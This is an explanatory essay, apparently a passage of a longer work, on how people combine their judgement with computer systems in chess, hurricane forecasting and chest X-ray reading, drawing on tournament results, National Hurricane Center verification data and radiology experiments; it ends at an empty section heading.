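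### How an engine chooses a move

The mathematician Claude Shannon set out the basic method in 1950. The engine considers each legal move, each possible reply, each answer to that reply, and so on, producing a tree of possible games. There are about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, so the engine has to stop somewhere and score each position it has reached. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move.

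Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth +3 and −1 to White, and the replies to B lead to positions worth +1 and 0. Black would choose the −1 position after A and the 0 position after B. White should therefore play B, even though A could lead to +3.

For decades, programmers wrote chess engines' scoring rules by hand, with a value for each piece and adjustments for how well it was placed. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way and examined about 200 million positions a second. Such engines could miss anything that happened beyond the last move they searched, a problem known as the "horizon effect".

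Engines later came to use trained networks for much of the scoring. AlphaZero, built by DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. Its network estimates who is winning and which moves are worth searching. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, added a network in 2020. An engine's search is a simulation, like a weather forecast, but the rules of chess determine exactly what position follows each move, so only the scores are estimates.

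### Advanced and freestyle chess

Kasparov thought that people and computers had complementary strengths, so he proposed that they play chess as partners. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) describes the first "advanced chess" match, which he played against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. Each player had a PC with chess software and chose his own moves. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. That is plausible, but two short matches are weak evidence.

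In 2005 the Playchess website held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. ChessBase counted about 50 teams in the qualifier in *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. Grandmasters and the strongest computers joined at the next stage, where each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Two entries used Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, one with 16 processors and the other with 32. Both went out before the quarter-finals, as ChessBase reported in *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

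Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire who entered as "ZackS", won the tournament. Some of the grandmasters they faced had ratings about 1,000 points higher. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5–1.5 in the final, where he worked with another strong player and his own computers.

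Kasparov's explanation was that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong player with a machine and a worse process. An interviewee in Communications of the ACM later said this was valid "in all fields of human-machine cooperation", but chess tournaments are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

### Method, hardware or luck?

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then investigated different lines, and they compared the promising ones on two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They had studied how each engine scored particular kinds of position, which helped them choose between the engines when the scores differed.

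Preparation mattered too. Stephen had tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of earlier games on the website, and he had found their 16th move in a recent correspondence game. The players also had some contextual information, as Dobrov had slowed down early in the game, which suggested to them that he had not prepared for this opening.

On move 23, they rejected a pawn move that almost every engine ranked first and moved their queen to induce Black to misplace his queen. They won, though the win alone doesn't show that the override was right. In the next game they needed only a draw to win the match, which an engine that evaluates only the board doesn't take into account. They accepted when Dobrov offered a draw, even though Fritz scored their position as slightly better.

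Superior hardware can't explain their victory, because they used three ordinary PCs and engines available to other teams. Luck is harder to rule out, because they won only one of the four games in the final and had reached a position in an earlier match that they thought was probably lost. Nobody tested how the same two people would have done with a different method. However, ChessBase later reported that Cramton had qualified for the final of the eighth freestyle tournament, which is some evidence of lasting skill.

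Better evidence comes from Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*. They followed 112 players across three kinds of tournament: ordinary chess, "centaur" chess (people playing with engines), and engine chess, in which people set up the engines but don't choose the moves. In ordinary chess, players rated 183 points higher were about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In 905 centaur games, chess ratings made almost no difference. Engine ratings, where available, made no detectable difference either.

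A player's record in earlier centaur games did predict success. A one-standard-deviation increase in a rating based on that record raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points. Players who had used more kinds of engine also lost less often. This supports Kasparov's view that working well with engines is a separate skill from playing chess, although a good record could partly reflect a faster computer. The results don't show that the teams were better than engines alone, because teams were compared only with each other.

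### How the human share shrank

Unaided engines soon did better in freestyle chess. In 2007, Mission Control, a 32-processor machine playing without human help, came first of 112 entrants in a qualifier, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). But it came only sixth in the final (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Vasik Rajlich, who had written a leading engine, won the final playing with his wife Iweta, an international master. In 2017, an engine came first in a large freestyle tournament and the best human-engine team came third. The entrants and computers differed each time, so these results show a trend but not exactly when human help stopped improving play.

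Correspondence chess gives players days to consider each move, and its international federation allows them to use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, compares his result with Hans Berliner's in the fifth. Berliner finished with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error.

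The 34th final began in December 2024. By 23 August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games, all of them draws, according to Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. Some of the unfinished games may still end in a win, since players might finish the most even games first.

These draws are weaker evidence against human contributions than they seem. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, as many players believe, then two people with strong engines will usually draw whether or not either of them adds anything. The choice of opening also affects how often games are drawn. Stockfish and Leela, another leading engine, drew 47% of their games in a 2025 engine championship final, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). The organisers imposed the openings, so neither side could choose a safe one. Still, whatever correspondence players now add to their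 engines' moves rarely changes the result.

In *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated a team to see why a strong engine is hard to improve on. The team paired Maia, a network trained to imitate strong amateur players, with a version of Leela, which had learned only from playing itself. When the two chose different moves, a "manager" program picked one. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

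When the team's two members were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40% of the points and Leela alone 35%. The table shows how the same team did with different managers.

| Who chose between the two moves | Share of points |
|---|---|
| A strong version of Stockfish, at its best | 50% |
| A network trained on the results of the team's games | 54% |
| An "oracle" that could simulate both members and the opponent | 80% |

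The strongest Stockfish manager would have scored 94% if it had played its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it picked moves that only an equally strong player could follow up. The trained network did better because it had learned where each member tended to do well. Expertise in the task is therefore not enough to choose well between two partners.

With a somewhat stronger Leela, both practical managers still improved on Leela alone. With much stronger versions, only the oracle could. Maia apparently still suggested a few valuable moves, but too rarely for the managers to identify them reliably. This fits the pooled experiments, in which teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human. But the simulation involved no real people, and a human partner could do things these managers couldn't, such as asking the engine to search a neglected line more deeply.

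### The case for keeping a human

Edwards argues that people can still see further than engines when the pawns are locked in place and a plan takes dozens of moves. In one of his games, played before engines used neural networks, the engines recommended castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win.

His example against newer engines is less convincing because, although he may have found something they had missed, it didn't win him the game. In the 32nd final, he planned to make his opponent advance a pawn step by step until it left a weakness. By his count, the first part took 37 moves. He thought he could force the next advance, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another plan, and the game was drawn.

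Kasparov said in 2017 that he was still confident a team with the right operator could beat the best machines. The simulated oracle shows that this is possible in principle, but the operator would have to recognise the rare occasions when the engine is wrong. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that as an engine gets stronger, a person has fewer chances to improve its moves but can still make them worse.

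They also argue that the human contribution can shift to other tasks. Even in engine chess, someone chooses the engine, adjusts its settings and prepares its openings. Krakowski and colleagues found that players with better records at this lost fewer games, though the study covered only 122 engine games. This is a good reason to keep a person in charge of the setup, but not to let that person overrule individual moves.

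### What players learned from the machines

Engines can also improve the decisions people later make without them. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied the spread of early chess computers, which reached different players at different times. Players who trained with them improved, especially where human training partners were scarce. But the computers did not make typically human mistakes, so training with them did not teach players to exploit such mistakes.

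Go, a board game in which players surround territory, offers a larger record. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's choice. This required simulating 58 billion game patterns. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these moves were more strongly associated with good decisions than in the past.

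Professional chess players study with programs like the one that graded their moves, so copying a program's moves would raise their scores. But these programs beat the best human players, so players who copy them well probably do play better. A comparison over time can't show how much of the gain came from the programs, or whether players understood the new moves or had only memorised them.

Schut and colleagues (2025) tested understanding more directly, in an experiment that Ciancarini and Pareschi describe. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that corresponded to chess concepts. They kept the concepts that seemed teachable and contained information missing from human games, then found positions that illustrated each one. Four elite grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts.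 They did better on the new positions than on the first set.

Four players are too few to show how large such gains usually are, and solving selected positions is easier than noticing the same idea during a game. But the grandmasters chose their final moves without AlphaZero's help, so they had learned something they could use on their own. This form of human augmentation doesn't require the person to know when to overrule the machine.

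## Hurricane forecasters and weather models

Computers can't calculate the weather as exactly as a chess position, but forecasters have used computer simulations since the 1950s, and within days they can compare each forecast with what happened. The National Hurricane Center, a US government office that covers the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, lists the errors of individual official hurricane forecasts back to 1970 in *Forecast Verification* (2026). Its forecasters see the models' predictions before publishing their own. The Center later scores both, so it can check hundreds of times a year whether the forecasters improved on the models.

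### How the models work

A physics-based model starts from measurements of the current atmosphere and solves equations to predict how it will change. The equations in the American Global Forecast System (GFS) describe how wind, moisture and heat move (Michigan Public, 2025), and each run requires a supercomputer.

The measurements always have gaps, and a small error at the start can grow into a large one after a few days. Forecasters therefore run a model many times from slightly different starting points. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. If the storm crosses an island in 40 of 50 members and heads out to sea in the other ten, the forecaster can see which path is more likely and how uncertain the forecast is.

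The average of the members is often a better forecast than any single run. If one run puts the storm 60 miles too far west and another puts it 40 miles too far east, their average is off by only 10 miles. Averaging helps much less when both runs are too far west.

The newer AI models also start from current conditions, but they apply relationships learned from past weather instead of solving the equations. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that developers train them on global records that combine decades of observations. The models learn from these records how variables such as pressure, wind and temperature relate over space and time. Applying those relationships is so much faster than solving the equations that Hogsett thinks forecasters may soon have thousands of possible outcomes for each storm. He also values the AI models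 because their errors differ from those of the physics-based ones.

The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but underestimated the storms' strength so much that a simple baseline did better, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms.

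### From model to warning

The Center issues a forecast for each storm every six hours. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that begins at 12:00 Universal Time. The official forecast is due at 15:00, but the GFS run that starts from the 12:00 measurements isn't ready until about 16:00, so the forecaster has to use the 06:00 run. A program shifts that run so that the storm's position and strength at 12:00 match what observers found.

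This corrects the starting point but doesn't update the model's conditions around the storm. The forecaster may therefore have information about those conditions from satellites, radar and aircraft that the latest available run lacks.

The forecaster also looks at consensus aids, which combine several models. Some are plain averages. A more elaborate one, HCCA, uses a formula that weights each model by its past performance and tries to correct its usual bias. Meehl and Grove found that experts tend to do this kind of task badly in their heads.

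The forecaster then sets the official forecast of the storm's track (where its centre will be) and intensity (its highest sustained wind) for eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead, and explains the reasons in a published "discussion". The Center also decides which coasts need a watch or a warning. In the United States, it issues watches about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds or a storm surge, and warnings about 36 hours before.

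### How the 2025 forecasts scored

After the season, the Center reconstructs each storm's path and strength from all the available data. Track error is the distance between the forecast and reconstructed positions, in nautical miles (a nautical mile is about 1.15 ordinary miles). Intensity error is the difference between the forecast and reconstructed wind speeds, in knots (nautical miles per hour).

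Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so the Center also calculates skill:

skill = 100 × (baseline's error − forecast's error) / baseline's error

The baseline for tracks is a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the surrounding weather. If its average error is 191.0 nautical miles and the official forecast's is 49.2, the official forecast has a skill of 74%.

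In 2025 the Center used AI models in its operations for the first time. Google DeepMind developed one of them in partnership with the Center. The table shows average Atlantic track errors in nautical miles, with every model scored on the same forecasts. The DeepMind figures are for its ensemble average.

| Track forecast | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
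| Official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| HCCA consensus | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| European physics-based model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| GFS | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| Baseline | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 377.2 | 428.8 |

The forecasters did much better than either physics-based model at most lead times, and slightly better than HCCA up to 96 hours. But DeepMind's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the forecasters' between 24 and 72 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues call this "slightly" better, which seems to understate the difference. At 120 hours the official forecast was 3% better than DeepMind's, but that comparison uses only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms.

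In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's advantage appeared at longer lead times. Its error was almost the same as the forecasters' at 24 hours, but at 96 hours it was 56.7 nautical miles, compared with their 77.8.

The forecasters did better on intensity. These are the average errors in the Atlantic, in knots.

| Intensity forecast | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
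| Official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| HCCA consensus | 9.2 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| European physics-based model | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| GFS | 12.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| Baseline | 13.7 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |

Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that DeepMind beat the official intensity forecast at most lead times. In the Center's final figures, DeepMind was ahead at only three of the eight lead times, between 36 and 60 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters had smaller intensity errors than DeepMind at all eight lead times, with a difference of 2.4 knots at 72 hours, though other aids beat the forecasters at some lead times.

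These records can't measure how much models help forecasters, because nobody scores a forecaster who works without them, but they do show whether forecasters improve on the models alone. In 2025, the forecasters' track predictions were generally better than all the guidance except the best model. Between 2023 and 2025, their Atlantic track forecasts were about as skilful as the leading consensus aids, so even before DeepMind's model arrived they added little to average track accuracy.

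The figures for 2026 are worse for the forecasters. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compared forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones at five days, Local 10 reported. Its model roughly matched the official forecast on intensity, where HCCA did best. These results come mostly from Pacific hurricanes, since the Atlantic had none until 7 October, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). The Center usually publishes its own verification the following spring.

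### What forecasters still add

The best evidence for human judgement comes from rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. It accounted for about 10% of the Atlantic forecasts in 2025. The Center scores these predictions with the critical success index:

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose storms intensify rapidly ten times, and a forecaster predicts six of these but misses four and raises two false alarms. The index is 6 / (6 + 4 + 2), or 0.5. From 2023 to 2025 the official forecasts had a higher index than the models in both oceans, and they correctly predicted a larger share of the events.

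That comparison favors forecasters who readily predict rapid intensification, because it covers only storms that did intensify rapidly at some point and leaves out false alarms for storms that never did. But the Center also compared intensity errors in all cases where rapid intensification was happening or forecast. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts were still more accurate than the models at nearly every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, they were among the most accurate only up to 36 hours ahead.

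Forecasters of ordinary weather also improved on some computer forecasts but not others. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak et al., 2014) reports that, over two decades, forecasters at this American center predicted next-day heavy rain (an inch or more in 24 hours) 20% to 40% better than two American models and 5% to 15% better than the European model. The forecasters also improved on standard statistical forecasts of maximum temperature several days ahead, but not on the best ensemble after a program had corrected its biases.

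When forecasters changed a predicted temperature by 8°F or more, the change generally helped a lot. A forecaster who makes a change that large probably has a definite reason. The result therefore gives some support to overriding a formula only on clear evidence, an idea Grove and Meehl had been unable to test.

Hurricane forecasters have unusually many chances to learn from results. They use judgement to estimate the chance that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. In 2025 they made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic, and their two-day probabilities generally matched how often cyclones formed. Their seven-day probabilities were less reliable, as they too often gave low probabilities to disturbances that did develop.

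### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa formed in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025 and struck Jamaica a week later. The first official forecast, in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025), greatly underestimated the storm's strength. Forecasters expected it to strengthen slowly and reach winds of 70 knots by the morning of 26 October, in close agreement with HCCA. A day later, the winds were 145 knots.

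By the afternoon of 23 October the models predicted rapid intensification, and all 50 members of DeepMind's ensemble forecast that Melissa would become a major hurricane. The storm's winds were still only 40 knots and its structure was poor, but forecaster Philippe Papin followed the models and predicted winds of 125 knots. He was more cautious about the track. DeepMind's average track had jumped from the northeastern side of the models' range to the southwestern side, while two regional models had moved the other way. The Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025) records that he moved the official track only slightly south, to a blend of the DeepMind and HCCA tracks.

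The next night, most models predicted a weaker storm than before. Forecaster Beven disagreed, explaining in the Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 15* (2025) that the models had weakened Melissa mainly because their tracks took it near or over Jamaica, while the official track kept it at sea for at least 72 hours. He chose a peak of 135 knots, at the high end of the guidance. This is a good kind of override, because he knew why the models' figures were lower and had a specific reason to think that cause did not apply.

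An override on 25 October turned out worse. About 40 of the 50 forecasts in DeepMind's ensemble showed Melissa reaching Category 5, the highest class of hurricane, which begins at 137 knots. Papin wrote in the Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet" because the track was uncertain, and he kept the forecast peak at 135 knots. Melissa came ashore at 160 knots. The delay was short, and the Center still gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, according to *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025).

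Reinhart reported in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that, over the whole of Hurricane Melissa, the official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than every model up to 96 hours ahead. DeepMind's track forecasts were as good as the official ones or slightly better. One official forecast, made four days ahead, put the track within 11 nautical miles of where Melissa struck. Some of that accuracy was luck, since the average four-day error is about ten times larger.

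### Should forecasters stop adjusting the models?

The case for letting a machine forecast a hurricane's track is now strong. When the official track differs from DeepMind's, it has tended to be less accurate, and blending DeepMind's track with those of weaker models can reduce accuracy. Even when blending helps, a program could do it. Human chess players similarly had less and less to add as engines got stronger.

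Forecasters can fairly answer that nobody knew before the 2025 season which model would perform best. When a dozen models are compared, one is likely to come out ahead partly by chance. That was a good reason for caution in 2025, but it is a weaker one after a second season in which the same model forecast storm tracks best.

Forecasters can also detect faulty guidance. In 2025 the GFS had its largest five-day errors in 20 years, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), and a bad season for the GFS usually means a bad one for the official forecast. That year, though, the official track errors stayed below their five-year average. During Melissa, Papin discounted the GFS because its track had been too far east since the storm formed. But HCCA also did much better than the GFS, with a 96-hour error barely half as large. A formula can learn to give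 less weight to a model that is usually wrong, but it is harder to automate Beven's judgement that the models were wrong that night for a particular reason.

Hogsett's answer to whether AI will replace forecasters is a "resounding 'no'". He argues that experts have to understand each model's strengths and weaknesses, make sense of conflicting output and explain the risk coherently. He also says the official forecast has been more skilful than any individual model. The Center's own 2025 figures contradict this for tracks, but his other points don't depend on it.

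Forecasters also decide what to measure. When Hurricanes Humberto and Imelda were close together in 2025, the models produced conflicting tracks for Imelda. The Center sent an aircraft around both storms on the same flight for the first time to collect more data for the models.

Another defence is consistency. A model's track can swing back and forth every few hours, while forecasters prefer to move theirs gradually in case a shift proves temporary. From 2023 to 2025, the official track changed less between forecasts than the tracks from the main physics-based models and consensus aids. Local 10 says the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this, because people find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps changing. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were smaller overall than the official forecast's. But its track kept shifting,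 and Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

A program could also smooth DeepMind's track, for instance by averaging its last few runs, so a fair test would compare the forecasters with a smoothed version. Average errors don't show which adjustments are worth keeping, so the Center could also publish how often departures from the best guidance reduced the error and how often they increased it. On present evidence, forecasters should start from the strongest track guidance and depart from it only for a reason they can state, but use their judgement more freely on intensity.

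### Warnings and evacuations

A hurricane warning has to cover a stretch of coast because the storm may not follow the forecast track. In the Atlantic in 2025, the average official track error at 36 hours was 43 nautical miles, so warning only the towns on the forecast track would often miss the ones the storm hits. Warning a longer stretch of coast protects more towns, but it also makes more people close their businesses and leave home unnecessarily. Physics can't determine how far to extend the warning, because that depends on how much risk people think justifies one.

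The Center has settled some of these trade-offs by rule. It sizes each circle that forms the forecast "cone" on its maps to contain two thirds of its recent track errors, so the storm's centre can be expected to fall outside a given circle about a third of the time. A cone that covered nine tenths of past errors would miss fewer storms but alarm more people. Even the critical success index contains a value judgement, because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

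On 9 October 2026, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Advisory Number 12* (2026) listed a hurricane warning from Ocean Springs in Mississippi to the far side of Bay County in Florida, roughly 200 miles. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. The warning meant that the Center expected hurricane conditions "somewhere within the warning area", so it could be correct even if many of the people it covered did not experience them. Local officials decide on evacuations, and the Center told residents to follow their instructions.

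A more accurate forecast does not always change what people should do. The day before Melissa reached Jamaica, Beven wrote in the Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025) that there was "no practical difference" between a Category 4 and a Category 5 landfall there, because both cause catastrophic wind damage. In the Center's error scores, a wind speed error in that range still counts as much as an error of the same size at any other wind speed.

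Jamaica's government decided which communities to evacuate. The Gleaner's *McKenzie to recommend mandatory evacuations for vulnerable communities* (2025) reported on 25 October that the local government minister, Desmond McKenzie, would ask the prime minister for a compulsory evacuation. The prime minister then ordered seven communities on the south coast to evacuate, on the advice of the disaster agency, which lists them in *Mandatory Evacuation Order Issued for Several South Coast Communities* (ODPEM, 2025). McKenzie was also concerned about rescuers, and said the government could not ask them to risk their lives after so many attempts to get people to leave (The Gleaner, 2025).

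Many residents stayed. Only ten people boarded the bus the government sent to Old Harbour Bay. A man in Port Royal told The Gleaner (2025) that he had survived Hurricane Gilbert and trusted the small islands offshore to break the waves. The Independent's *Jamaican prime minister implores public to shelter from Hurricane Melissa* quoted another who had had bad experiences of government shelters. In Jamaica Observer's *‘Not our first hurricane’* (2025), a hotel manager told AFP that people preferred to be at home in case a window blew out.

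Some of these reasons are about facts and others about values. A model of the coastline could help to predict whether the islands would protect Port Royal from the surge, but it couldn't settle how much discomfort in a shelter someone should accept to avoid a small chance of death. The government could have addressed the complaint about shelters by improving them, but a better forecast would not have addressed it.

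Some people changed their minds when they saw the sea. About 180 residents of Rocky Point and Portland Cottage had moved to shelters by 27 October. A councillor told The Gleaner (2025) that worsening conditions had persuaded many who were reluctant at first. Those who stayed in Port Royal could learn little from the storm about whether staying was wise, because Melissa's centre came ashore at New Hope, in the west of the island.

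## Doctors reading medical images with AI

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, often never find out whether they read a scan correctly, whereas hurricane forecasters learn within days how far off they were. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, and doctors tend to order further tests only when a scan already looks suspicious. Radiologists therefore get few chances to learn when an AI tends to be right and they tend to be wrong.

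*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways to use AI in breast screening. It can replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), sort the mammograms by risk before anyone reads them, or advise the radiologist on each one. A radiologist who gets advice from AI has to combine its opinion with their own, which turns out to be hard. Sorting determines how much human attention each mammogram gets.

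### Advice on every X-ray

The most detailed evidence on AI as an adviser comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays of past Stanford patients. The radiologists estimated the probability that each abnormality was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad categories of abnormality: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

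Every radiologist saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI could not use this information because it had learned only from images, about 224,000 of them. Clinical history can matter a great deal. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

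Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the AI's predictions. Others read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. The researchers could therefore see how each radiologist's judgement of the same X-ray changed.

To score the answers, the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient, and counted an abnormality as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with these specialists, who can also be wrong.

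The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the abnormality gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI scored 0.85, and a formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided ones scored 0.88, so there was some room for the combination to beat the AI alone.

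When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the gap between their own probabilities and those predictions shrank by 18.3%, but their average error did not significantly improve. Clinical history reduced the error by 4.0%. This modest gain may be slightly overstated, because the specialists who set the standard for measuring error had also read the history.

Neither unfamiliarity with the AI nor carelessness explains the result. The radiologists had read about the AI's performance and seen 50 examples of its output, and only 16% thought it was inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, and radiologists spent about 4% longer on a patient when they had the AI.

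On average, the AI's advice made little difference, because it helped in some cases and did harm in others. It helped when the AI gave a probability close to zero, and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also improved the judgements of radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that the patient did not have the abnormality. The harm is puzzling because someone who reasons perfectly could ignore extra information, and so can't expect to do worse with it.

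### What a second opinion is worth

To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is if the patient has the disease than if they don't. Suppose a radiologist thinks the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, and the AI's prediction is three times as likely for patients with pneumonia as for patients without it. Multiplying the odds by three gives 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

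The researchers' model lets real people depart from this:

log(new odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(old odds)

Here *b* is the weight a radiologist puts on the AI and *d* is the weight on her own opinion. Both are 1 for the ideal reasoner. She shows automation bias if *b* is larger than *d* and automation neglect if it is smaller. In the version of the model that best fitted the data, *d* was 0.88 and *b* was 0.26, so evidence from the AI that should triple the odds raises them by only about a third.

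Automation neglect, or giving the AI's reading too little weight, can explain why the radiologists gained less from the AI than they could have, but not why they sometimes did worse with it. Someone who underweights good evidence still adjusts their judgement in the right direction, but not far enough. The researchers attribute the harm to what they call signal dependence neglect, meaning that the radiologists treated the AI's reading and their own as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

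### Counting the same shadow twice

A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own can count the same evidence twice. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, and a certain faint shadow is three times as common in patients who have it. The radiologist sees the shadow, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, and correctly estimates a 25% probability of pneumonia. The AI detects the same shadow and also gives 25%. The AI's estimate adds no new evidence, so she should stay at 25%. If she treats it as an independent opinion, she triples the odds again and arrives at 50%.

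Whether this matters depends on the radiologist's decision threshold. The median radiologist in the experiment behaved as if a false alarm were half as bad as a miss, which implies ordering follow-up when the chance of pneumonia is above one in three. She would therefore order no follow-up if she put the chance at 25%, but would order it at 50%. Of 100 such patients, 25 have pneumonia. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as two, following up none of them causes 50 units of harm from 25 misses, while following up all of them causes 75 units from 75 false alarms. Seeing the AI's prediction raised the harm by half, even though the prediction was exactly right.

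Automation neglect would reduce this error. If the radiologist gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, her estimate would rise only from 25% to about 31%, and she would still take no action.

Double counting can also move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the shadow is large, the history is worrying, and she starts at 60%. The AI again gives 25%. It usually gives a much higher figure for a shadow this large, so she should lower her estimate. If she ignores the overlap, she will raise it instead, because only 10% of patients have pneumonia and a prediction of 25% on its own is evidence for the disease.

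The real radiologists behaved similarly. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities with it than without it, while the ideal reasoner would have reported lower ones. Agarwal and colleagues also used the theory to sort the readings by whether AI advice should help someone who double counts. The error in this table is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict (0 or 1). The average error over the whole experiment was 0.22.

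| What double counting implies | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice should help | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Advice could help or harm | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Advice should harm | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The AI's advice was good but had no average effect, because the gains in a quarter of the readings almost exactly cancelled the losses in the rest.

The radiologists neglect the AI's evidence, though how much is less certain. The 0.26 compares their response with the strength that evidence would have if it were independent of their own, an assumption that often overstates its strength. When the researchers allowed for the overlap, the weight on the AI was 0.53, still only about half the weight on the radiologist's own opinion. Some of the neglect may be a crude correction for this overlap. A radiologist who knows that the AI uses the same X-ray might discount everything it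 predicts, which would be sensible when it repeats what she already saw but would waste useful information when it has detected something she missed.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect, in an experiment where the AI gave its recommendation in words instead of as a probability. But radiologists vary a lot in how much AI helps them. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 48% of them did better with the AI. Later analyses of the same data found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

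### Sending each case to a person or to the AI

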